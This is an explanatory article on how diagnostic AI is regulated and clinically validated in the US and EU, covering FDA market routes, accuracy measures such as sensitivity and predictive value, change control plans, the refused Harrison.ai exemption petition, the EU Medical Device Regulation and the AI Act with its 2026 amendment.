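# Regulation and clinical validation of diagnostic AI

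## Diagnostic software as a medical device, and how its accuracy is measured

Diagnostic AI is software that analyses medical images, signals such as heart tracings, or patient records, and reports a finding, a risk or a diagnosis. Most of it now uses machine learning, in which developers fit a model to past cases with known diagnoses and then use it to score new ones. Much of this software is legally a medical device. The maker usually has to submit evidence to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and must monitor how the product performs after hospitals buy it. The amount and kind of evidence required depend largely on what the maker says the software is for.

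### From sorting scans to deciding alone

US federal regulations, published online as the eCFR, divide radiology software by function. Triage software analyses incoming scans and notifies chosen clinicians when one looks urgent. It may not point to a location on the image or remove any scan from the reading queue, so a radiologist still reads every scan as usual. Detection software marks areas that may show an abnormality, such as a nodule on a chest X-ray, but does not suggest a diagnosis. Diagnostic software for suspected cancer describes how suspicious a lesion looks. A combined type, for fractures as well as lesions, finds and characterises abnormalities. The clinician makes the decision with all four types.

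Other products leave much less to the clinician. IDx-DR, from Digital Diagnostics, analyses photographs of the retina in adults with diabetes. According to the FDA record in Innolitics' *K203629*, it is intended to "automatically detect" diabetic eye disease that is more than mild. No eye specialist has to look at the photograph first.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, treats autonomy as a spectrum. Its *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) places software whose output a clinician weighs before deciding anything at one end, and software whose output changes a patient's care with no human step in between at the other. Many products fall in the middle. In one of IMDRF's examples, software searches health records for adults with prediabetes and shows clinicians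 the patients whose scores pass a threshold. A clinician reviews every patient on that list but nobody reviews those below the threshold, so for them the software in effect decides alone. IMDRF still rates the risk as fairly low, because prediabetes is not urgent and ordinary check-ups offer other chances to find it. The same design would be riskier for an urgent condition such as stroke.

### Intended use

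IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2013) defines the term as software intended for one or more medical purposes, such as diagnosis or monitoring, that achieves them without being part of a hardware device. SaMD can run on an ordinary computer or a phone. The term excludes software whose purpose is to drive a hardware device, such as a scanner, though regulators still regulate that software as part of the device.

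The software's purpose is determined by its intended use, which is the manufacturer's objective intent as reflected in its specifications, instructions and other information. IMDRF adds that this information may include sales and marketing material. The UK government's guidance, *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software*, explicitly includes promotional materials in its definition of intended purpose. A company therefore cannot safely advertise an app as a cancer detector while calling it a wellness aid in the manual.

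A good statement of intended use is specific. IMDRF lists the medical purpose, the disease, the patients, the users, the setting, the contraindications, and the inputs and outputs with their place in the clinical workflow. On this view, two otherwise identical products with different contexts of use are distinct devices. For example, software might show trends from a wearable monitor to people with heart failure. If only the patient sees the trends, the patient has to judge when a change is worth a call to the doctor. If the doctor sees them too, the risk of a patient misjudging a change is lower, but the display has to make sense to both of them. Although the code may be the same, evidence from one setting does not automatically cover the other.

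### Risk classes

Regulators classify devices by risk and scrutinize the riskier ones more closely. Diagnostic software does harm mostly indirectly, through the information it gives, as when a missed tumour goes untreated or a false alarm leads to a needless biopsy. Engineers usually describe risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. IMDRF concedes that there is no broad agreement on how to estimate the likelihood of software failure, and suggests that makers assume the failure will happen and work out the consequences.

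IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) categorizes software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the clinical decision relies on the software's output. Category IV has the highest impact.

| Condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives the next step in care | Output only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

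The wording can change the category of software for skin lesions. Software that itself identifies a lesion as malignant or benign falls in category IV, while software that takes pictures and tracks growth to supplement what the clinician already knows falls in category III. A product for several conditions takes the highest category that applies to any of them. If lay people will use software for a serious condition without professional support, the condition counts as critical.

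The grid provides a common vocabulary but has no legal force. Each jurisdiction has its own device classes, and the EU's differ from the three used in the US. According to the FDA, general controls alone cannot give reasonable assurance that a class II device is safe and effective, so the agency adds special controls, such as performance standards. Retinal diagnostic software is in class II. The neighboring entry in the eCFR covers a class I device, a lamp that tests visual function by showing the patient a pair of brush-like images. Its makers do not have to notify the FDA before selling it.

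All the radiology types described above are also in class II, so the class alone is a poor guide to how much a product decides. The special controls are a better guide. A maker of triage software has to show effective triage, for instance that clinicians get to urgent scans sooner, while a maker of diagnostic software for suspected cancer has to show that clinicians read scans better with it than without.

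### Before and after sale

In premarket review, a regulator examines evidence about a product before it may go on sale. Postmarket monitoring checks the product's safety and performance afterwards. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017) describes how, before launch, the maker gathers evidence on accuracy, reliability and limitations in the intended setting and with the intended users. After launch, the maker collects complaints, safety data and data on performance in real use, and corrects problems.

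Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes a request to replace some FDA review with postmarket monitoring, which the consultancy Rubrum Advising filed for the company Harrison.ai. Makers that already had clearance for radiology AI would have been able to meet postmarket study requirements instead of submitting new applications. The FDA refused in April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of postmarket monitoring, among other reasons, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (2026). The limits of monitoring are a serious concern because a hospital notices a false alarm when the follow-up test comes back clean, but a tumour that both the software and the radiologist missed leads to no complaint until much later, if ever.

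### Sensitivity, specificity and the share of alarms that are right

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. A flagged patient will want to know how likely they are to have the disease. This probability is the positive predictive value, which neither sensitivity nor specificity alone gives. It depends heavily on how common the disease is among the people tested.

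Suppose a product with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity tests 1,000 people. The table shows the results in a clinic where 20% of those tested have the disease and in a screening programme where 1% do.

| Of 1,000 people | 20% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 200 | 10 |
| True alarms | 180 | 9 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 1 |
| Healthy people | 800 | 990 |
| False alarms | 80 | 99 |
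| Alarms that are correct | 180 of 260 (69%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |

The software is equally good in both columns. In the screening programme there are simply so many healthy people that a tenth of them far outnumber the sick. With sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and prevalence *p* (the share of people tested who have the disease), the general formula is:

PPV = (*Se* × *p*) / (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*))

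A quicker calculation uses the positive likelihood ratio, which IMDRF defines as sensitivity divided by one minus specificity. Here it is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so an alarm multiplies the odds of disease by nine. Odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. Odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, a probability of 8%.

Manufacturers often add extra sick patients to a test set. The eCFR allows this for combined detection and diagnosis software, to the extent needed to include enough cases from important groups. Sensitivity and specificity can remain reasonably accurate if the extra cases resemble those a clinic would see. A positive predictive value calculated directly from such a set reflects its artificially high prevalence, so anyone who wants the figure for a particular clinic has to recalculate it with that clinic's prevalence.

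### Thresholds, the ROC curve and calibration

Most diagnostic models produce a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the score above which a patient is flagged. Lowering it catches more sick people but also flags more healthy ones, so a single model has many possible pairs of sensitivity and specificity. One mammogram triage product, in an FDA record that Innolitics reproduces, flagged 6.37% of scans at a sensitivity of 84.4%, after adjustment to the screening population. Assuming, for illustration, that 5 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, the product would flag about 64 of the 1,000, and roughly 4 of those 64 would have cancer. That may be acceptable for triage, where a false flag only moves a scan up the queue, but it would be hard to defend in software that sent women straight to biopsy.

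The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC helps in comparing models, but two models with the same AUC can differ a good deal at the threshold a hospital uses.

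The AUC also does not measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match the actual frequency of disease. Of 100 patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20 have the disease. If a fault halved every risk the model reported, the AUC would stay the same because the ranking of patients would not change. But patients with a true risk of 20% would be given a risk of 10%, and a doctor who orders a scan at 15% would miss them. Calibration is not among the example measures that the eCFR gives for radiology software, or in the 2017 list from IMDRF, although both lists are open-ended.

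All these figures are estimates from a sample. A product that finds 9 of 10 cancers and one that finds 90 of 100 both have a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 55% to nearly 100% for the first and about 82% to 95% for the second. US rules therefore require enough cases from each important group of patients and each type of imaging equipment, not only a large total.

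### The three questions of clinical evaluation

Makers have to establish more than accuracy. IMDRF's 2017 framework divides clinical evaluation into three questions, all of which makers should answer for every product.

Valid clinical association means that the software's output is linked to the disease. A manufacturer can often establish this from published research or professional guidelines. If the link is new, as with software that predicts a decline in health from mood, pollen count and blood pressure, the manufacturer may need to do a new analysis or a trial.

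Analytical validation checks whether the software turns its input into accurate, reliable and precise output. Developers can usually do this with curated databases or previously collected patient data.

Clinical validation tests whether using that output achieves the intended purpose in the target population, in the context of care. The maker can rely on studies of the same intended use, justify extrapolating from studies of a different use, or collect new data. If the evidence falls short, one option IMDRF offers is to narrow the intended use to what the evidence supports.

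Under IMDRF's definition, a maker can clinically validate diagnostic software by measuring its sensitivity and specificity in the right people, without proving that patients do better. IMDRF defines a clinically meaningful output by its positive impact on health, but it counts outcomes related to the software's function, including diagnosis, as that impact, and most of its example measures are accuracy statistics. The main dispute about evidence for diagnostic AI is whether accuracy is enough.

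The framework was never binding. The FDA adopted it as guidance in December 2017 (McCarty, *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, 2026) and withdrew that guidance on 7 January 2026, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin (*"Deregulation" on the Menu*, 2026). Another law firm, Akin Gump, described the withdrawal as part of a more deregulatory approach to digital health (*FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*, 2026). The three questions remain a convenient way to ask what a study has shown.

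### Kinds of evidence, from the laboratory to the ward

Studies of diagnostic AI differ in how closely they reflect the care of real patients, and fewer studies come close to it. In its comments on the Harrison.ai petition, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) told the FDA that prospective trials of AI devices remain "relatively lacking". A study of routine use can still lack rigour, since it may have no fair comparison group. The order below does not include regulators' records or surveys of hospitals, because they seldom measure accuracy.

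- Retrospective test: the software processes data collected earlier, and nobody's care changes.
- External validation: a retrospective test on data from places that supplied none of the training data.
- Local validation: a hospital tests the software on its own data.
- Reader study: clinicians judge the same cases with and without the software.
- Shadow deployment: the software runs on live patients while those who treat them cannot see its output.
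- Prospective study: researchers enrol patients first and then record how the software performs in their care.
- Randomised trial: chance decides who gets care with the software, and researchers compare the results.
- Study of routine use: researchers measure what happens once the software is part of ordinary work.

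## What the US Food and Drug Administration requires before sale

Makers of diagnostic software can reach the US market by three routes: a 510(k) submission, a De Novo request or premarket approval. The route depends on the device's risk class and on whether something similar is already on sale, and it largely determines how much the maker has to prove.

### Three routes to market

In a 510(k) submission, named for a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the maker compares a new device with one already on the market, known as the predicate. Sales may begin only once the FDA finds the new device "substantially equivalent" to the predicate, as the agency explains in its notice of the Harrison.ai petition. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), AI software can be equivalent to a device without AI that has the same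 intended use if, among other conditions, the software raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

A manufacturer still needs data to show that its product is equivalent to one already on the market. For imaging software that advises a clinician, the main evidence is typically a reader study. For software that works more independently, the FDA puts more weight on standalone performance, meaning how often the output is right when nobody intervenes. Both kinds of study can use stored scans, so a product can go on sale before it has affected any patient's care.

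The De Novo route is for a new kind of device that has no predicate, an older product to which the maker can compare it. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the agency can put such a device in class I or II if general controls, with or without special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The maker must support that assurance with its own evidence. Once the FDA grants the request, the product can serve as a predicate for others.

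The FDA requires premarket approval for devices in class III, the highest-risk class. A device belongs in this class if there is too little information to say that general and special controls would be enough, and if it supports life, matters greatly for preventing harm to health, or carries a potentially unreasonable risk. Each maker has to prove that its own device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. Few diagnostic AI products now need premarket approval. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms did until January 2020, when the FDA moved it to class II.

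Most products take the 510(k) route because most now have a predicate. Radiology alone has several class II device types that a new product can fall under, and every De Novo decision adds another. *April 2026* (2026), from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, counts 26 AI products cleared by 510(k) that month and one that went through De Novo. One of the 26 was 3Shape's TRIOS Dx, which checks mouth scans for tooth decay and wear. Its predicate was a dental monitoring product that had come through De Novo.

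### How one decision sets the terms for the next product

When the maker of the retinal system IDx-DR applied to the FDA, no device on the market diagnosed eye disease from a photograph without a specialist. The FDA granted the De Novo request in April 2018, relying on a prospective trial in primary care, and created a new class II device type, the retinal diagnostic software device. Every later product of that type must meet the special controls the FDA wrote, which the eCFR lists.

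A maker must document the algorithm and state the minimum specifications of the camera. It must test the product under the conditions in which people will use it and report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, with confidence intervals, for every result the software can give. It must also measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera. It must supply a training programme for operators and test whether it works. The label must warn that the software gives only a screening diagnosis, that it does not look for other diseases, and that patients need follow-up care.

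Several of these controls compensate for the absence of a specialist. An eye doctor who gets a blurred photograph will ask for another one, while an autonomous system depends on a trained operator and its own checks of image quality. The controls set no minimum sensitivity. In practice, a new device is measured against the performance of its predicate. Its maker must show the FDA that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate, but no longer has to establish that software may screen for diabetic eye disease on its own.

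The special controls apply from the date of the De Novo decision, but the FDA can take years to write them into the published regulations. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) records a final order on software that analyses images from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a tiny camera. The classification dates from 12 December 2023, nearly three years earlier. The special controls for this software address false positives and algorithm failure, among other risks.

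### What the 2025 draft guidance asks for

Each set of special controls is short and applies to one type of device. The FDA set out its general expectations for AI devices in its January 2025 draft guidance. These are recommendations, and a maker may use another approach that satisfies the law.

Much of the draft concerns data. The FDA wants makers to say where and when they collected the training and test data, how much they have, what its limitations are, and whether any of it is synthetic. Makers should also explain the reference standard, which is the best available evidence of what each patient had. If clinicians supplied it, the FDA wants to know how many took part, what their qualifications were, what information they could see, and how they settled disagreements. These details matter because a model can learn from flaws in the data. If every photograph of a melanoma includes a ruler,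 the model may learn to detect rulers, and a test set with the same flaw will not expose the problem.

The FDA wants test data kept away from the developers and, in general, taken from different sites than the training data. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Makers who rely on foreign data should explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States. Developers may clean their training data by removing incomplete or duplicate records, but they should process test data only as the finished product would. Many machine learning engineers call the data they use to tune a model "validation" data, but the FDA uses the word only for showing that the finished product meets the needs of its intended use.

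Overall accuracy can hide poor results in one group, so makers should report performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment. The FDA does not expect a sample large enough for statistically firm results in each group unless the maker claims something specific about that group. A small sample would reveal very poor performance in a group but not a moderate weakness.

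The maker should also show the FDA what users will see, for example with screenshots, sample reports or a recorded demonstration, and explain where the software fits into the clinician's work. If a hospital can change the decision threshold, users should be able to tell which setting is active.

Labelling should tell users that the product contains AI, what data the maker used to develop and test it, how well it performed, and where it is weak. It should also help hospitals give it the right data. In the draft's example, a field labelled "sex" means sex at birth in one system and self-reported sex in another. One optional format for the labelling information is a summary sheet called a model card.

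A monitoring plan sets out how the maker will detect and respond to a decline in performance after sale, such as one caused by changes in the patients, the disease or the input data. The FDA generally does not require a plan in a 510(k) submission unless the special controls for that device type call for one. It may add this requirement to the special controls after a De Novo request, or make a plan a condition of premarket approval. So most new diagnostic AI can reach the market without the FDA reviewing a plan to check whether it keeps working. Makers still have to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

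### Still a draft

The FDA had meant to publish its draft guidance on AI-enabled device software functions by September 2024 but moved it to the next year's list, according to King & Spalding's law-firm summary, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025) reported that two large trade associations found the draft partly redundant with existing guidance.

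The FDA's device centre put the final version of its lifecycle guidance on the B-list in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. The centre publishes B-list documents only as resources permit, and it did not publish this one that year. On 1 October 2026, the agency named the final version among its top priorities for fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). A first draft of guidance on generative AI is another priority, following a discussion paper the FDA (2026) published in August. The lifecycle guidance was apparently still a draft in early December 2026.

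The draft's top-priority status is only a statement of intent. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* commits the device centre to act on 80% of drafts in general within three years after comments close, and on all of them within five, as resources permit. For this draft, the three years end in about April 2028.

### Updating a model without a new application

Machine learning models often improve with more data, but a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a cleared device normally needs a new 510(k). The maker can avoid this by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the planned changes without a new submission. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance on them for AI devices two years later. Plans can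 cover both manual and automatic updates.

Suppose a company sells triage software that checks adults' head CT scans for bleeding. Its clearance covers scanners from two manufacturers. The company expects that hospitals with a third manufacturer's scanner will want the product, and that the model will miss more bleeds on that scanner's images until it is trained on some of them. A plan for adding that scanner would have three parts, all written before the FDA reviews the original product. The numbers are invented.

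1. The description of modifications says what will change. The company will retrain the model with scans from the third manufacturer's machines and add them to the list of compatible scanners. The software will still analyse CT scans of adults' heads and will still only notify a clinician.
2. The modification protocol says how the company will make and check the change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the procedure for releasing updates. The company might commit to a test set from three hospitals that supplied no training data, with specialists deciding which scans show bleeding. To pass, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity on the new scanners must be at least 85%. Specificity must meet a similar floor, and the results on the two original scanner types must not get meaningfully worse.
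3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks and says how the company will limit the risks. More hospitals could use the product, but retraining might make it worse on the old scanners. The company would therefore repeat the original tests and keep the old version ready in case it had to withdraw the new one.

After retraining the model, the company runs the tests it promised. If the new version finds 276 of 300 bleeds, its sensitivity is 92% and the lower end of the confidence interval is about 88%, so it passes this test. If it finds 46 of 50 bleeds, its sensitivity is also 92%, but the lower end of the interval is about 81%, so it fails and the company cannot release it under the plan. The company also cannot lower the floor to 80% after seeing the result, because that would depart from the plan the FDA reviewed.

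Other changes would fall outside the plan, and the company would generally need a new submission for each. Detecting strokes as well as bleeds would change the intended use. Analysing children's scans or MRI images would need evidence the company has not committed to collecting. Removing scans from the radiologist's queue would make the tool riskier than one that only sends notifications. Minor fixes that never needed a submission do not belong in a plan, and the company documents them.

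It is not always clear whether a change is a minor fix or a significant change, and a company that misjudges this may not find out until years later. Innolitics' *A note too far* (2026) describes a warning letter to Nihon Kohden Digital Health Solutions, which the FDA posted in July 2026. The company had documented an internal analysis concluding that a software update from October 2022 needed no new 510(k), but the FDA disagreed with one answer in that analysis. An authorised plan would settle such questions in advance, at least for changes that the maker can foresee.

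Patryk Dabek of Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues studied AI devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most makers had no predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society reported the findings in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

### The refused exemption

A change control plan covers foreseeable changes to one product. The Harrison.ai petition of October 2025 would have gone further by letting experienced makers launch new products without a 510(k). It covered software for detection, diagnosis of suspected cancer, combined detection and diagnosis, and triage. A company with a clearance for any of the first three types could have launched new products of any of those three. To launch a new triage product, it would have needed an earlier triage clearance. Makers would still have had to meet the existing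 special controls, and they would also have had to monitor their products after sale, adopt transparency measures and provide user training.

In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai argues that regulation slows the adoption of diagnostic AI in the United States. It says the country may be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, yet AI assists with only about 1% of its diagnostic radiology tasks, far less than in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. The company describes software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings, whereas its nine US clearances cover 13. It argues that the delay harms patients whose scans wait overnight in rural hospitals. This harm is real, but the figures come from a company with a product to sell, and slow adoption may have causes other than regulation.

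The law lets the FDA exempt a class II device if a 510(k) is not needed to assure safety and effectiveness. One factor is whether users would readily notice a harmful change in the device before it hurt anyone. The petition to exempt radiology AI argued that radiologists would, because they look at the images themselves. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA replied that the truth is often unknown when the reader has to act. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The FDA's answer seems right to me only in that it fits the software's purpose, because radiologists would have less need of the software if they could reliably spot every error by eye.

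The agency also rejected the idea that one clearance shows a maker can be trusted with the next product. Detecting a nodule and judging whether it is cancer are different tasks, and makers have to test them differently. The FDA looked at all the 510(k)s it had cleared under one product code over several years. It had put every one on hold during review, in each case partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results, and many came from makers that already had a clearance for similar software. The FDA also objected that it would have had no way to evaluate each maker's postmarket plan.

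Harrison.ai interprets the same statistic as a sign that the FDA's expectations are the problem. A hold may follow from a weak product or from a study design that reviewers disliked, so the statistic alone cannot show whether the company is right. Data on how often a hold led a maker to improve or narrow its product would help, but Harrison.ai complains that the FDA does not systematically track when makers remove findings in response to its feedback.

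Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The RSNA pointed out that the exemption would have covered entirely new products, including ones with novel architectures, as well as modest updates. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency considered the exemption contrary to the public interest and beyond its legal power. A petition of this kind succeeds automatically if the FDA does not respond within 180 days. The agency refused this one on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the deadline.

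Harrison.ai supports proposals for the FDA to accept standalone tests in place of reader studies, make more use of foreign data, and count faster reading as a clinical benefit. The first proposal rests on the claim that clinicians routinely check AI output. Reader studies test whether clinicians do this well enough, so dropping these studies would mean assuming that they do.

### The withdrawn guidance on clinical evaluation

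Akin Gump notes that the FDA gave no reason when it withdrew IMDRF's clinical evaluation framework in January 2026. The framework had informed the agency's approach but did not change what makers had to submit, so the legal standards for the three routes remain the same.

In practice, manufacturers have lost a general explanation of how the pieces of evidence fit together. The lifecycle draft covers much of the same material in more detail, but it is not final. Makers of radiology software can still use older FDA guidance on testing detection software. Makers of newer kinds of products have less guidance, so they have more reason to ask the agency for advice before starting an expensive study.

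### What equivalence says about benefit

Critics of the 510(k) route argue that equivalence to an older product, called the predicate, is weak evidence of benefit, because the predicate may never have had to show that it improved patient outcomes. For example, two triage products can both alert radiologists quickly to a bleed without either maker having had to test whether more patients survived. Repeated comparison could also lower standards over time. If each product were two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, the fifth product after the original would be ten points less sensitive than the original.

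The law limits one source of drift by requiring a new product to match the version of its predicate that the FDA originally cleared or approved, not a version updated under an authorised change plan. This keeps the comparison tied to evidence that the agency has reviewed, but it does not limit drift across a long chain of separate products.

Defenders can reply that a 510(k) for diagnostic AI involves more than a comparison on paper, because makers must also meet special controls and submit performance data. The holds show that reviewers examine those data closely. Reader studies also have direct value because they measure whether clinicians reach the right answer more often. Requiring a trial with patient outcomes for every finding would take years and could keep useful software from hospitals with too few radiologists.

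That reply is strongest where doctors already know that earlier detection helps and have a treatment ready. For example, a more sensitive test for diabetic eye disease is likely to save sight if the patients it flags get treated. The reply is weaker where extra findings may lead to biopsies and treatment for disease that would never have caused harm, because better detection can then leave patients worse off. The 510(k) route does not systematically distinguish between these situations. The FDA's 2026 list still placed guidance on choosing a predicate, and on when a 510(k) needs clinical data, in its lowest category, "under construction".

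## What the European Union, the United Kingdom and international bodies require

For most diagnostic software sold in the European Union, the maker gathers the evidence and pays a notified body to examine it. A notified body is a private organisation that a member state has authorised to assess devices. No central EU agency clears medical devices. Once the notified body issues a certificate, the maker puts a CE mark on the product and can sell it throughout the EU. The main law is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). A companion regulation covers in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood or tissue.

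### Rule 11 and the class of diagnostic software

Rule 11 of the MDR assigns software to one of four classes, which are I, IIa, IIb and III in rising order of risk. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy on device regulation, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

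Read literally, Rule 11 would put much software in class III, since a wrong diagnosis of almost any serious illness can kill. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a group of national authorities chaired by the European Commission, interpreted the rule less strictly in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019). It matched the EU classes to the IMDRF grid, where the category also depends on how much the decision relies on the software.

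| Condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives the next step in care | Output only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

In the group's examples, software that analyses images to guide treatment of acute stroke is in class III, and software that diagnoses depression from a symptom score is in class IIb. Software that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor is in class IIa.

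No cell in the grid is class I. The maker of a class I device can normally declare that it meets the law, but a notified body must assess devices in every higher class. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the broad wording of Rule 11 put many products in a higher class than expected. The European Commission's evaluation found "unnecessary up-classification", particularly where software only indirectly influences a clinical decision.

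### What a notified body checks

A notified body audits the maker's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. It also examines the technical documentation, which includes the risk analysis, the software tests and the clinical evaluation.

A notified body assesses the file of every class III device. In class IIb it has to assess at least one representative device from each group with a similar purpose or technology, and in class IIa at least one from each broader category. It samples other files in later years, so a company with several class IIa products can be selling one whose file nobody outside the company has read yet. The FDA, by contrast, reviews a submission for each new product that takes the 510(k) route.

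Notified bodies were scarce when the MDR took effect in 2021, and manufacturers had to wait for certificates. Lawmakers therefore extended the transition for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the class, so some diagnostic software can stay on sale until then without a certificate under the newer, stricter rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) counts 51 notified bodies under the MDR and 19 under the in vitro regulation.

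### Clinical evaluation

Under the MDR, clinical evaluation is the process in which the maker collects and assesses clinical data to verify that a device is safe, performs as intended and brings a clinical benefit. The maker writes a plan, reports its conclusions and keeps updating them after the device goes on sale. The data can come from the maker's own studies, published research or data on an equivalent device. Makers of class III devices generally have to run a clinical investigation, a study of the device in people. Makers of class IIa and IIb devices can often rely on existing data.

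Relying on another product's data is harder than citing a predicate is in the United States. The maker has to show that the two devices are similar technically, biologically and clinically, and for software this comparison includes the algorithm. The maker also has to show that it has sufficient access to the other product's data, which few companies would give a competitor.

The Medical Device Coordination Group's 2020 guidance on evaluating software is based on IMDRF's three questions, so the framework is still useful to manufacturers who sell in Europe, even though the FDA has withdrawn it.

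Like IMDRF, European law counts outcomes related to diagnosis as a clinical benefit, and under the group's guidance, the benefit of software may be accurate information about a patient. A CE mark, like a 510(k) clearance, therefore doesn't require proof that the software improves patients' health.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, a 2024 EU law, covers AI in every sector and imposes most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, explains that AI is automatically high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. Since Rule 11 leaves so little software in class I, nearly all diagnostic AI meets both conditions.

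Suppose the invented company that sells triage software for bleeding on head CT scans brings it to Europe. The AI Act's data governance rules require its training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative of the patients and the setting, and as free of errors as possible. If the training scans came from large city hospitals and the customers are small hospitals with older scanners, the company has to address that gap. It also has to look for biases that could harm patients. A 2026 amendment lets it use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose, but only if other data would not do and under strict safeguards.

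The software must also keep automatic logs of its operation. If a doctor discovers that the software failed to flag a patient's bleed three weeks earlier, the logs should help the company work out what the software did with that scan and whether it made the same mistake elsewhere.

Human oversight requires the company to design the product so that users can understand its limits, resist trusting it too much, and override it. In a triage product, the most important limit is that an unflagged scan may still show a bleed. The last group of duties, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires the company to state the product's accuracy in the instructions and make the product resilient to faults, unusual inputs and attacks.

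A maker that breaks these duties can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog. Hospitals that use high-risk systems have separate duties.

Device law already requires makers to manage risk and validate software. The AI Act adds an explicit requirement for representative training data, which the MDR lacks, and explicitly requires makers to design systems for logging and human oversight. A good maker would do most of this anyway to pass its clinical evaluation, but the AI Act gives a notified body firmer grounds to object when a maker has not.

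### One file for two laws

In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group and the Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member states' representatives, issued joint guidance on how the AI Act and the MDR apply together. A maker can meet both laws with one quality management system and one set of technical documentation, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements during the ordinary device assessment. A high-risk label under the AI Act does not raise a product's class under the MDR.

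Under the AI Act, the maker of a system that keeps learning after sale can describe future changes at the first assessment, and those changes then do not count as a substantial modification that would trigger a new one. This resembles the American change control plan, but the MDR has no formal equivalent yet.

The guidance is not binding, and its dates are wrong because it predates the 2026 amendment. By 1 August 2027, the European Commission must publish new guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law.

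### The 2026 amendment

On 7 May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament, the member states and the European Commission agreed to amend the AI Act. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has been in force since 27 July. It keeps medical devices under both the AI Act and medical device law, but postpones the AI Act's high-risk duties for them by a year, to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national assessment systems were delayed.

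| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Notified bodies for devices may begin assessing high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidelines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify which duties makers may partly skip |
| 27 January 2028 | The 18 months end |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for medical devices |

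Notified bodies' interim power to assess diagnostic AI expires about six months before the duties begin. Those that want to continue will need a designation under the AI Act itself before it expires. To make this easier, the amendment provides for a single application where device law allows one. A shortage of designated bodies in 2028 would repeat the problem the MDR had in 2021.

Lawmakers gave the European Commission the power to limit duties in response to complaints about duplication. The Commission can relax a requirement where device law gives equal or better protection, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. Risk management and quality systems look like the easiest requirements to relax, because device makers already have both. Until the Commission acts, makers have to plan to meet every requirement.

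The AI Act will apply to products already on sale by 2 August 2028 only if their design changes significantly after that date. If at least one unit was lawfully sold before the deadline, later copies of the same type and model are treated the same way. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and it is not yet clear how many public hospitals that covers.

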